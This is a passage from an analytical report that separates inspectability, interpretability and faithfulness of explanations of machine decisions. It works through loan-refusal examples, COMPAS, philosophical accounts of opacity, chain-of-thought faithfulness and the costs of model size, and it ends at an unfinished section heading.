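# Inspectability, interpretability and faithfulness: three separate properties of explanations of machine decisions

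## What the three properties are

Inspectability, interpretability and faithfulness affect whether people can know why a machine reached a decision. A system is inspectable if someone can see its parts, and interpretable if a person can follow how those parts lead to the decision. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision. Writers on artificial intelligence often treat the three as one, usually calling them something like "transparency". This does little harm for a small published formula, because the written formula provides all three. Large systems can have one property without the others. Anyone can download certain language models and look at each of their billions of numbers, but nobody can work out an answer by reading through them, and the fluent explanation such a model writes for its answer may not describe what actually produced it.

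### Models, networks and explanations

A *model*, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score. It contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A training procedure runs the model on many examples and gradually changes the parameters until the outputs are close to the right ones. Developers write the procedure and choose the examples, but training determines the parameter values. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of such systems.

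A *neural network* is a model made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. An *activation* is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. Someone with a copy of the network can record any activation exactly, or overwrite it and see what happens to the output. Barez and colleagues remark that biological brains do not offer that kind of access.

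A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. The network produces it piece by piece, in the same way as the answer. Whether it matches the computation that led to the answer is an open question in each case, even though it reads like a record of how the model got there.

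A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after the fact. One common type, *feature attribution*, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Another type is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticizes this practice and says that "explanation" most commonly refers to a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what a black box does.

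### A loan refusal

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula, with income in tens of thousands a year, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years as a customer

An applicant earns 40,000, has missed two payments and has been a customer for one year. The score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the lender refuses the loan.

If the lender prints the formula in the refusal letter, the applicant can see every part of the system and redo the sum in under a minute. The formula is also the procedure that led to the refusal, so it cannot misdescribe the decision. The system is inspectable and interpretable, and it is its own faithful explanation.

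Suppose instead that the letter contains one sentence: "One fewer missed payment would have brought approval." This is true, since 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. The applicant no longer sees the formula, although the lender's staff still do. The sentence is easy to follow and faithful in what it states, but it leaves out that another 10,000 of income would also have been enough (10 − 6 + 1 = 5), as would two more years as a customer (8 − 6 + 3 = 5). Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, call faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to give anyone insight.

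If the letter instead read "Your employment history is too short," the explanation would be just as short and readable, and a lender might well care about employment history. But it would be false, because the formula has no term for employment history. An applicant who believed it and stayed in the same job for another year would reapply with a score of 4, because of the extra year as a customer, and be refused again.

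Finally, imagine that the formula has a million terms and the lender prints all of them. Every part is still visible, and the printout is still an exact account of how the lender decides. But a person reading one term a second without stopping would need more than eleven days to finish, and could not keep the whole formula in mind. Rudin cites psychological research that puts the number of things people can handle at once at about seven, give or take two. The two short sentences are as readable as before, but the applicant can no longer tell by hand which one is true. A computer still could, by rerunning the formula with one fewer missed payment.

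### What each property belongs to

Inspectability depends on who has access to a system and what kind of access they have, so the same model can be fully inspectable to the engineers who built it and closed to the people affected by its decisions. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) gathered 98 concepts containing the word "open" from the academic literature, from open-source software to open-heart surgery, and sorted what their definitions have in common. It named one theme inspectability, the possibility or the right of an outside party to inspect what is inside. This definition does not require the party to understand what it finds. Access also comes in degrees. A company may let customers send inputs to its model over the internet and read the outputs, or it may let them download the model, and only the second lets them look at its parameters. Barez and colleagues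 note that research on internal mechanisms needs activations and the ability to change them, which developers of commercial systems often withhold.

Interpretability depends on both the system or explanation and the person trying to follow it in reasonable time. A loan officer may easily follow a formula that an applicant cannot. Rudin holds that interpretability cannot have an all-purpose definition because what makes a model understandable varies by domain; having few terms, for example, helps in some fields but not in others. *Opacity*, the lack of some kind of knowledge about how a system works, also varies with the person. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists developers, domain experts and ordinary users as people to whom the same model may or may not be opaque.

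The term "black box" obscures the difference between these two properties. In Rudin's account, a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Disclosing the secret three-term formula would stop it from being a black box, but the million-term formula is already public and remains a black box because it is too complicated.

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a system, and it does not depend on the reader. "Your employment history is too short" would be just as false if nobody opened the letter. *Plausibility*, an explanation's power to convince, does depend on readers, and people easily mistake it for faithfulness. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) warn that language models produce explanations that sound plausible and that human judges rate highly, while it remains unclear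 whether these explanations capture the factors responsible for the model's predictions. They add that a useful explanation has to leave out what did not matter. A letter that repeated the whole application form would mention the missed payments, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

An explanation can be faithful to a system in two ways. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if, when run as a model, it gives the same outputs as the system. It has *mechanistic faithfulness* if its steps also correspond to the system's steps. Suppose most of the lender's customers who miss payments have recently changed jobs. The rule "refuse anyone with less than two years in their present job" might then agree with the formula on nearly every applicant, though the formula contains nothing about jobs. Rudin gives a more serious example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released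 prisoner will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race, though both factors correlate with race in the data. A second model could therefore imitate the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that uses race, and a judge who read that rule as an explanation would be badly misled about how the original model works.

The difference matters most when the inputs change. An applicant who is new to their job, with an income of 40,000, no missed payments and one year as a customer, scores 9 and gets the loan, but the rule about jobs would have predicted a refusal. Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks may likewise behave identically on a test while one relies on sound features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

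These terms are easy to confuse when they are applied to chains of thought. For a dissertation on tutoring software, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, Karbasi (2026) had commercial language models predict whether a student would answer the next exercise correctly and write out their reasoning. Karbasi describes the reasoning as inspectable rather than automatically faithful, and cautions that a readable rationale is not a verified causal explanation. The caution is right, but "inspectable" there applies to the text. Karbasi used the models through their makers' online services and could not see their parameters or activations, so the models were not inspectable to Karbasi in the stricter sense.

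### Conflicting uses of the words

The terms "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" are common in the literature, but their meanings vary. In its guidance on managing AI risks, which it is now revising, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) matches each term with the question it answers. The computational linguists Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues do the same in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019). The table compares their questions with those in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

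| Word | NIST | Baan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened in the system | What is happening within the model |
| Explainability | How the system made the decision | Why the model produced this output |
| Interpretability | Why the system made the decision, and what it means to the user | How easily a person can understand an explanation |

The question "why" falls under interpretability for NIST and under explainability for Baan and colleagues. NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support one another, while Baan and colleagues judge both transparency and explainability by their interpretability and faithfulness. They also deny that a developer can make a model transparent merely by handing over all its parameters, which they say "appears to be cheating". *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats interpretability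 and explainability as components of transparency. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that in 10 of 15 interviews, practitioners took interpretability to mean an understanding of the model's inner workings regardless of any particular output, whereas NIST ties the word to the meaning of the output.

Researchers also disagree about whether the term "interpretability" can apply to large neural networks. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models designed so that people can understand them, and uses "explainable" for adding a second model to a black box. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the whole effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, including work on networks not designed to be readable. A large language model is therefore a standard example of an uninterpretable system in Rudin's usage, but the main object of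 interpretability research in Barez and colleagues' usage. Moshkovitz and colleagues side with Rudin on the distinction, but they still had to search for "interpretability" when collecting papers on post-hoc methods because so many of those papers use the term to describe themselves.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others use the terms interchangeably. This confusion also harms evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what explainability was to achieve. The percentages are approximate, since the classifier agreed with a human check on 88% of 25 sampled answers, but the gap is too wide for this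 to change the conclusion. Even careful definitions can combine two properties. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) requires an explanation to be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. The false sentence about employment history fails that standard because it is inaccurate, and the million-term printout fails because people can't understand it.

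From here on, this report uses "interpretability" in a narrow sense, to mean that a given person can follow, in reasonable time, how a system or an explanation of it leads to the decision. "Interpretability research" refers to the whole field, as it does in Barez and colleagues' work. The report uses "transparency" and "explainability" only where a source or a law does.

This report reviews evidence on how far the three properties vary independently. It begins with conceptual analysis, mathematical results, experiments with people, and tests of explanation methods on systems whose true mechanism researchers already know. It then covers the internal workings of language models, what those models write about their own states and reasoning, the law, and systems in everyday use.

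## Conceptual analysis: whether one property guarantees another

The philosophical debate about machines whose workings nobody can follow began with computer simulations, such as climate models, and later writers extended it to machine learning. Writers in this debate have proposed several competing lists of what a person might fail to know about a system. Most of the lists separate access to a system from understanding it, but they place the boundary differently.

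### Opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. What counts as relevant varies. One mathematician, for example, may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Humphreys argues that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

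A system can be opaque in this sense even to someone with complete access to it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its user would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

In a 2004 book, Humphreys suggested that such a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is not the obstacle. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Reading a long program step by step could take more than a lifetime, and even a reader who finished might not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result. This last objection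 is the most serious because more time would not solve the problem.

Humphreys defines opacity relative to what a particular person knows. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to language models and narrows it to cases where the decision-maker or responsible person cannot survey the steps in time. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can currently survey a language model's steps as it runs, and that it is not obvious they could always do so afterwards. When a reader asked whether the term also covered phones and refrigerators, Schliesser replied that it depends on who is responsible. On that view, a refrigerator is not opaque just because its owner cannot explain it. Interpretability, as defined above, can instead be assessed for anyone, including a loan applicant who has no responsibility for the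 decision.

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and the mathematics of machine learning, which optimises over very many dimensions, does not match the scale of human reasoning. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this mismatch as a variant of Humphreys's opacity. Education can help people who cannot read code, but a trained engineer with full access still faces the mismatch.

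### What a person has to know to follow a system

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. One is *simulatability*, which a model has if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This is close to interpretability in the narrow sense. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

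A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" for one branch of a decision tree. Lipton warns that these explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who saw only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

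*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, whereas Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Knowing this about how a model was trained does not help an applicant understand a particular refusal.

A model can easily have simulatability without decomposability, or the reverse. If the lender renamed "missed payments" to "variable 17", an applicant could still do the sum but could not say what that variable meant. If the million-term formula used only plain quantities such as income and rent, each term would make sense by itself, but nobody could do the sum by hand.

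Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, use a different scheme. An *opaque* system hides how it maps inputs to outputs, either because its owner keeps it secret or because inspecting it gives no insight. An *interpretable* system has mathematics that the user can see, study and understand. A *comprehensible* system produces, along with its output, words, images or other symbols that help the user relate the output to the input. They point out that a comprehensible system can be opaque. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level indicators, without describing how the tests work, but can take a colleague through the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to diagnosis.

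This scheme makes inspectability part of the definition of "interpretable", since the user must see the mathematics. Doran and colleagues say that users must supply the reasoning that connects the symbols to the output, and that people with different background knowledge may reach different explanations. Their definition of comprehensibility does not require the symbols to describe what produced the output, so a fully comprehensible system could consistently mislead its users.

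Creel divides the subject by what there is to know about a running program:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries it out.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Climate models show how a program can lose functional transparency even though people wrote all of it. Modellers combine many smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Each addition has to work with everything already there, and programmers often manage this with *kludges*, local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in climate theory. Creel, drawing on work by the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, argues that these fixes accumulate and may change the algorithm itself. A scientist who relied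 on the model's apparent high-level algorithm could then be wrong about what the program does.

Structural transparency can be missing even when people know the algorithm well. Creel reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about when they compared the results of running the same model in two standard software packages. Run transparency matters when the code is right but something else goes wrong. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

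A more ordinary example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. For each defendant, staff enter more than 130 pieces of information into a survey by hand. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries were wrong, more than half of the surveys would contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, the figure would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant could not learn from a correct account of the scoring rule that someone had mistyped their record.

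Creel holds that each kind of transparency can exist without the others, and criticises Lipton's simulatability for covering too little. Someone can trace one input to its output without understanding the model. In some programs, the only path anyone can easily trace may be the one that immediately produces an error message. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every path. A regulator may need to understand the whole model. An applicant wants to follow one refusal, and a single path can be enough for that because interpretability in the narrow sense concerns a decision.

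### Faithfulness and plausibility

None of these accounts covers whether an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) address that question for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and observe that many researchers conflate the two, often without naming either.

One way to get plausibility alone is to train a second model to write the explanations. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model learns to imitate how people explain their moves, but this training doesn't specifically reward it for describing how the first model chose. Lipton notes that its explanations may be unfaithful "however plausible they appear". Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that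 a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge would act on the explanation.

They also argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is too strong as a general rule, since someone who built a model to follow a known formula can compare an explanation with the formula, as with the loan letters. But the argument holds in the usual case, where nobody knows the mechanism and a high rating shows only that the raters found the explanation convincing.

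Explanations that improve people's decisions aren't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the system more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though every explanation is false by design. The example is artificial, but the same thing would happen to a lesser degree whenever plausible explanations tended to accompany correct answers.

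Jacovi and Goldberg's other main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers had tended to find one case in which a method misdescribed a model and then declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail this test, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of similar inputs. For example, a method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for answering questions.

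Their argument lacks the distinction between leaving something out and getting something wrong. The lender's sentence about missed payments left out most of the formula without being false. An incomplete explanation becomes false only if it is presented as covering what it leaves out. Faithfulness therefore varies in two ways: how much the explanation covers of what produced the decision, and how much of what it states is correct.

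An accurate explanation may still fail to answer someone's question. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same feature-attribution plot and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness is a relation between the plot and the model, and has little to do with what either of them wanted to know. Rudin gives an example in which heat maps showed which parts of a photograph a network used. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Both could correctly show which parts the network used without explaining why it scored the husky label higher.

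### Matching outputs and matching steps

Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but do not defend it, and simple arithmetic provides a counterexample. One program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, with running totals of 1, 3, 6 and so on up to 5,050. Another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, which also gives 5,050. The two methods agree for any upper limit. If someone explained the first program by describing the second, they would predict every output correctly but get every step wrong.

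Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this distinction for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic faithfulness *explanatory faithfulness*.

Their definition compares intermediate states. Suppose a network M processes inputs from a collection D, and let xᵢ be its activations at layer i. An explanation E must be detailed enough to run and produce its own values sᵢ for each layer. E is faithful to M over D to the extent that each sᵢ matches xᵢ. In the arithmetic example, the running totals would be the xᵢ, and an explanation that gave 10,100 as an intermediate value would fail even though its final answer was right.

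The definition leaves open how close a match has to be. It also ties faithfulness to a range of inputs, so an explanation might match a network's steps on English text but not on computer code. Someone must turn a sentence such as "the model looked for negative words" into a procedure that produces activations before it can be compared with the network. A copy of the network would get the best possible score because it matches every activation exactly, but it would not help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by adding a separate requirement that explanations compress what they describe.

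### Why "the actual mechanism" depends on the level of description

An explanation is supposed to describe what actually produced a decision, but the same event has more than one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The *computational* level covers what a system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The *implementation* level covers how a physical device carries out the procedure.

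At the computational level, both arithmetic programs add up the numbers from 1 to 100. At the algorithmic level, one keeps a running total and the other multiplies and halves. At the implementation level, each is a pattern of voltages in a chip. "It adds up the numbers" is therefore faithful to both programs, while "it keeps a running total" is faithful to only one. Whether either sentence describes the actual mechanism depends on which level is chosen.

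Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers already know essentially everything there is to know formally about neural networks at the implementation level, where a network is a series of matrix multiplications. Researchers still lack an account of the algorithm, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi place faithfulness at the algorithmic level. They also maintain that each network has a single ideal explanation at that level, a claim relevant to the mathematical results about uniqueness in the next section.

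Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the level at which it is judged. Creel describes programmers who call a ready-made function to integrate data, unaware that it handles their type of data in an unexpected way. Their account of the program matches the code they wrote but not the calculation the computer performs. If a cosmic ray flips a bit during a run, even a correct account of the calculation may be false of that run. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say whether it is faithful to the algorithm, the code or the run.

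Whether an explanation is faithful is still a matter of fact. "Your employment history is too short" is false of the lender's formula at every level, because nothing in the formula, the code or the chip corresponds to employment history. Explanations compete only when they describe the same level, so two explanations at different levels may both be true.

### The six possible guarantees

There are six possible claims that one of the three properties guarantees another, and each has at least one counterexample. Some of the counterexamples in the table are real and others are imaginary, but either kind is enough to refute a guarantee.

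| Present | Absent | Counterexample | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | Interpretability | Climate modellers can read all of their code but cannot follow how years of local fixes affect a forecast | Creel |
| Inspectability | Faithfulness | A developer publishes every parameter of a game-playing model, but its explanations come from a second model that imitates human players | Lipton |
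| Interpretability | Inspectability | A patient follows a doctor's account of a diagnosis without seeing how the tests work | Doran and colleagues |
| Interpretability | Faithfulness | A reader easily follows an explanation that highlights a few words, but the system chose the words at random | Jacovi and Goldberg |
| Faithfulness | Inspectability | A refusal letter gives the one rule that applied and keeps the rest of the lender's model secret | Rudin |
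| Faithfulness | Interpretability | A complete printed record of a program's run is exact but would take more than a lifetime to read | Creel |

Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of several conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model could contain hundreds of them. A client who meets one condition would be refused whether or not they met any of the others, so a refusal letter that states only that condition gives a true and sufficient reason. Rudin offers this as a way to give short explanations from long models, not as a defence of secrecy, but the client could check the condition against their own record without seeing the rest of the model.

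The doctor example depends on interpretability applying to explanations as well as to systems. A person can follow an explanation without inspecting the system, but cannot follow the system itself without learning something about its parts, either by looking or from a description. For example, Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner disclosed it, but a defendant today can neither see it nor follow it. Because following a system requires some knowledge of its parts, the claim that interpretability guarantees inspectability comes closer to holding than the other five.

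The properties are independent but still related. Someone with full access to the game-playing model could change its internal states and check whether the second model's explanations held up. Access therefore makes it easier to find out whether an explanation is faithful, without guaranteeing that it is.

### Models that serve as their own explanations

Rudin's answer to all this is to avoid separate explanations altogether. An inherently interpretable model, like the lender's three-term formula, supplies its own faithful explanation, because the explanation is the calculation the model performs. Rudin illustrates this with a list of rules that an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of the following is true:

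- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. A defendant can find the rule that applied in a few seconds. On the same data, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

The case against separate explanations is a dilemma. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be equivalent to it, so people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that does not match completely is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the people who receive it can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. In a real dispute that Rudin connects to the earlier example about race, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model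 depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not appear to be linear and may not depend on race except through its links with age and criminal history.

Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age and income. Such data usually allow many models that are about equally accurate, and a large enough set of them will probably include one that people can read. Rudin presents this as a conjecture supported by examples. If it is right, many decisions about loans or bail don't require a choice between an accurate model and a readable one.

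Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton argued that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough terms, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to compete with neural networks, and the processing can make those inputs meaningless to a reader, so the model loses decomposability despite its simple form.

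Lipton's argument does not refute the part of Rudin's claim that concerns faithfulness, because the million-term formula is still its own faithful explanation even though it is too long to follow. Rudin also does not claim that all linear models or rule lists are interpretable. Lipton refutes the common assumption that a model is interpretable just because it is a decision tree, regardless of how large the tree is or what its questions mean.

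Size also affects some readers more than others. Reaching any one of the 1,024 end points of a balanced decision tree takes ten yes-or-no questions (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An applicant could follow those ten questions without much trouble, but a regulator who wanted to know how the tree treats everyone would have to compare 1,024 paths. Lipton notes this difference between the size of a tree and the length of a path through it, and the same difference makes Rudin's short refusal letter possible.

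The part of Rudin's claim about faithfulness holds for a short rule list, because at that level of description the explanation leaves nothing out. It is less certain for more elaborate designs. Responding to Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that assigns weights to parts of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

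A similar doubt applies to one of Rudin's examples, a network that identifies birds. It compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up weighted similarity scores to reach its answer. Rudin says that these comparisons are the model's actual computations, and at that level they are. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, and a viewer who sees that two throats match cannot tell whether the score came from colour, texture or something a person would not notice. The explanation is faithful to the last steps but does not cover the earlier ones. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for small models that use meaningful quantities and weaker wherever a network has to learn its own features, as in language models, though some researchers have tried to build readable language models too.

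### Faithful to the model, false of the world

A faithful explanation describes a model, but people often want to understand the real process whose outcomes the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists cannot move from explaining the model to explaining the process just by improving the model and the explanation. Let f be the real process, h the model of it and g the explanation of h. Tests of reliability compare the outputs of h with the outcomes of f. Tests of faithfulness compare g with h. Neither compares how h works with how f works, so passing both cannot establish that g describes f.

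DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps indicated that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. A test confirmed this, as swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half of their performance on images from new hospitals. The heat maps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of disease, and only someone who knew about X-rays could tell them apart.

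More data exposed the problem in that case, but it would not always do so. Oh and Jin ask the reader to suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would then make identical predictions on all the available data. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but the data would contain no such patient. Researchers would have to create the case, for example by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, and to do that they would already need to know what the disease looks like.

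The argument also applies to a model that is right about every possible input. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as the two arithmetic programs do, so one perfect model might work as nature does and another might not. Both would be perfectly reliable, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who happened to have the first model would believe something true about nature, but only by luck. Oh and Jin accept that designers could help by building known causes into a model from the start, but they reply that the knowledge then comes from the designers and is only as detailed as what they specified.

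They conclude that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, which then need support from theory or experiment. That seems right, and it applies to readable models as much as to black boxes. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A completely readable version of the model would have faithfully shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who took this to mean that asthma itself protects patients might have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

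A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, so thought experiments can establish that the three properties are independent. They cannot establish how often explanations have one property without another in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe their system of random highlights as extreme, and Creel chose climate models because they are unusually tangled. Most explanations that people find easy to follow may also be roughly faithful, or few may be. Mathematical proofs about what happens as models grow can narrow the possibilities, but measuring the frequencies requires experiments.

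## Mathematical results on size, cost and uniqueness

A model can stay fully inspectable as it grows, because anyone with a copy can still look at any part of it. But reading every part takes longer. Reading a billion parameters at one per second would take about 32 years without a break, and many language models have far more than a billion.

Some models can grow far larger without making an individual decision much harder to follow. The ten-question decision tree in the previous section had 1,024 end points. A full tree with twenty levels has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, but each applicant faces only 20 tests. At one test a second, an applicant could retrace a refusal in 20 seconds, whereas a regulator would need about twelve days to read the whole tree. Neural networks have no such short path, because every decision uses nearly all the parameters in a standard layer.

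### Size as a source of opacity

Large networks differ from small decision trees in several ways besides size, and critics have blamed most of these differences for making networks hard to understand. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, proposes separating them by adding one property to a small model that everyone accepts as transparent and seeing whether it becomes opaque. Søgaard calls a model *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it turns its inputs into its outputs.

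Size alone can make a decision hard to follow. Søgaard considers a simple classifier that judges film reviews by weighing each word separately. A favourable 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a reader can accept that the four outweighed the two. As reviews get longer, they contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. The classifier still treats every word separately, but nobody can follow how the weights combine.

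Continuity, the use of quantities that vary smoothly instead of yes-or-no values, does not have this effect. A small tree that tests whether someone is above a certain height and age is easy to read. Nor does nonlinearity. Søgaard gives an example with two steps of a kind common in neural networks:

- if x is above 30, let f = 3x + 4; otherwise let f = x
- if f is above 15, output 4f + 3; otherwise output x

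A reader can work out with a pencil that the output is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Søgaard also argues that internal variables with no assigned meaning don't make a model opaque, since scientists routinely use such variables. Training on examples in a random order makes it hard to say how the data led to the parameters, but it doesn't make the finished model harder to follow.

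Søgaard also suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. This depends on what counts as small. Critics object that a long sequence of nonlinear steps is hard to follow, and Søgaard replies that the length is a matter of size. But a long calculation does not need many parameters. For example, a two-line rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this rule takes 111 steps and climbs above 9,000. The amount of calculation therefore matters as well as the number of parameters, and a language model reuses its parameters for every piece of text it writes.

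Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a gradual loss of transparency, with Lipton's three kinds of transparency as grades. A small decision tree is simulatable, and a larger one is only decomposable. If the tree grows further and tests complicated combinations of features, only its algorithm remains transparent, and people need mathematical tools to analyse the tree. They assume that every simulatable model is also decomposable, but the short loan formula with its "variable 17" is a counterexample. They do not give the sizes at which the grades change.

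Their view that a model combining the predictions of many trees meets none of the three grades is too sweeping. Anyone could follow three trees with two tests each, and Søgaard counts small forests of this kind as transparent. But a forest of 100 ten-level trees applies 1,000 tests to every applicant, so even the path to a single decision is long.

If size is the obstacle, an obvious remedy is to describe the network with something smaller. Søgaard compares this to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary has to leave out more and is more likely to misstate the plot. The best approximation minimises a weighted sum:

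disagreement with the network + λ × size of the approximation

The number λ sets how much weight brevity gets. If λ is zero, no explanation is better than a copy of the network, and if it is very large, the best explanation is a line or two long and may often be wrong. Søgaard notes that researchers can delete 19 of every 20 parameters from some networks with only a small drop in performance. In a network with a billion parameters, that would leave 50 million, which would take about 19 months to read.

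### The cost of finding a short explanation

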